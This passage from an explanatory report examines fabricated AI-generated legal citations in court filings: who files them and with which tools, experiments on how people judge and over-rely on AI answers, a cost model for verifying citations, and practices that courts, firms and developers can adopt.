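Publicity and punishment have not eliminated the problem. Vaquill found 207 US entries involving lawyers for 2025 and 361 for 2026 by mid-October.

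### Who makes the errors, and with which tools

About 59% of the US entries involve people who represented themselves, and 39% involve lawyers. Sud.ua's *Canadian Lawyer Fined $31,000 for Fabricated AI Court Precedents* (2026), which draws on a separate database, puts the self-represented share in Canada at 81%. People without a lawyer may not know that a model can invent a case, and may not have a subscription to a legal database, so their cases are weaker evidence of whether informed users adapt.

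Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, analysed 114 US cases from Charlotin's database and found that 90% of the law firms involved were solo practices or small firms. Determining whether small firms err more often would also require knowing their share of all AI-assisted filings.

Prosecutors and judges have made the same mistake. guestposter's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent, apparently taken from an AI answer in an internet search. In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit removed a Mississippi federal judge from a case over an order that cited a nonexistent decision and attributed declarations to fictitious people. A law clerk had used AI to help draft the order, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

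Courts usually don't identify the tool. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 117 name one. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 mention Claude, and roughly 30 to 40 mention products sold to lawyers, such as Westlaw's CoCounsel. ChatGPT may lead only because more people use it. The cases involving legal products show that lawyers still need to check a specialist tool's output, which fits the error rates of 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues found in such tools.

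According to Legal Reader's summary, LawDistrict classified 3,609 errors in the US cases. Of these, 53% were nonexistent cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real ones and 20% were false quotations. Misrepresentations are probably undercounted, because an opponent can expose an invented case with a quick search but has to read a real one to see that it doesn't support the claim.

The risk also varies with the question. The Sixth Circuit observed that AI is more likely to invent a case when few or no real ones support the lawyer's argument. Lawyers may also be most tempted to use a chatbot's citation then. Ghiorso's staff were in that situation when they turned to Google.

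### How well readers judge an answer

Whether a lawyer looks up a case depends partly on how likely the citation seems to be wrong. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They then compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from its internal probabilities.

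Readers overestimated how accurate the answers were when they saw the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, readers' estimates moved closer to that confidence, and readers became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. This remedy depends on the model's confidence being well calibrated, and post-training can damage that calibration.

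*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, also found that wording mattered. In their experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but…", participants agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves. Participants seemed to improve because they relied less on the AI's wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but…", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

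Links to sources can also help. In an experiment with 308 people reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but participants relied less on incorrect answers when the system provided sources.

In everyday use, people rarely open the sources an AI answer links to. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, users clicked a link in the summary on only 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. Searches that produce summaries differ from those that don't, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference, and many trivial questions aren't worth checking. Still, because so few people click the links,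 adding them is probably a weak safeguard by itself.

Experiments on warnings have had mixed results. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Mahjabin Nahar and colleagues tested 419 people and found that a warning helped them detect hallucinations without significantly reducing their trust in genuine content. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Jessica Bo and colleagues tested three ways of discouraging overreliance, including a disclaimer, on 400 people doing logic and estimation tasks. The three methods reduced reliance on bad advice but generally didn't improve people's decisions about when to rely on the model. A general warning is the same for every answer, so it can make readers more suspicious without showing them which answer is wrong.

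There is little evidence that experience solves the problem. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 law-school admission problems with an AI assistant. Participants overestimated their scores by four points on average, and those who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately. In a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. Both results are correlations from a single period, so they don't show what users learn after a serious mistake.

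### The cost of checking

Suppose a lawyer takes ten minutes to find a case and read the relevant passage, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Each check then costs $50, and checking a brief with 20 citations costs $1,000. If 5% of citations are false, the brief contains one false citation on average, and the chance of at least one is 64%.

Let c be the cost of a check, p the probability that a citation is false, d the probability that someone notices, and L the lawyer's loss if they do. Checking saves the lawyer money if

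c < p × d × L.

If someone always notices false citations, a $50 check pays when a false citation costs the lawyer more than $50/0.05, or $1,000. At *Couvrette*'s rate of $500 per invented case, the expected fine for an unchecked citation is $25, so not checking is cheaper. Clarke added the opponents' fees because a known price per fake might not deter attorneys, who, he wrote, "weigh risks and rewards for a living."

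The whole *Couvrette* penalty comes to about $4,800 for each of the 23 fake cases and quotations. The table uses that figure as the loss and still assumes that somebody always notices the fakes.

| False citations | Chance of at least one in 20 | Expected loss per unchecked citation | Checks per error found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 64% | $240 | 20 |
| 1% | 18% | $48 | 100 |
| 0.2% | 4% | $10 | 500 |

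With an error rate of 5%, checking is worthwhile if somebody notices at least about one in five false citations. At 1%, it is not quite worthwhile even if somebody notices every false citation, although 18% of unchecked briefs would still contain one.

A more accurate tool can therefore lead to filings with more false citations. Suppose 5% of the tool's citations are false, and lawyers check 90% of all citations and catch every false one they check. Then 0.5% of the citations they file are false. If the error rate falls to 1% but lawyers check only 20% of citations, the share rises to 0.8%.

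Lawyers who keep checking citations may still miss invented ones when these are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching cluttered images for an object missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained it, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. Reading cases is a different task, but a lawyer who has found 99 genuine citations may also check the next one less carefully.

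The formula leaves out losses that fall on others. An opponent has to search for cases that don't exist, and a client can lose a good claim. In *Williams v. Honl* (Lagesen, 2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals awarded the opponent $8,044.25 in fees over one brief containing fabricated law. Such awards give the lawyer an incentive that better reflects the total harm, but only when somebody notices the error.

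### Practices that the evidence supports

The cheapest useful step is to look up every citation in a legal database before reading any of them closely. If each lookup takes one minute, it costs $5. With a 5% error rate, and with just over half the errors being nonexistent cases, the lookup saves money on average if an invented case would cost the lawyer more than about $190. At a 1% error rate the threshold is about $940, well below the median payment of $3,000. Courts could run the same check automatically when they receive a document, and would then almost certainly detect invented cases.

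Looking up a citation doesn't show whether a real case supports the claim, so somebody also has to read the passage. The failure at the Illinois firm suggests that firms should name one person to do this instead of assuming that a later reviewer will. That person should work from the original decision, because asking the same chatbot to confirm its answer can repeat the error. If an ordinary database search finds no support for an argument, a chatbot's citation for it needs extra scrutiny.

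Developers can help readers decide what to check by having models express uncertainty about particular answers and link each claim to the exact passage that supports it. The experiments give less support for a fixed disclaimer under every reply.

When a false citation gets through, prompt disclosure limits the damage. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty had she been more forthcoming. The correction also has to cover the statement of law that relied on the false citation, because that statement may be wrong too.
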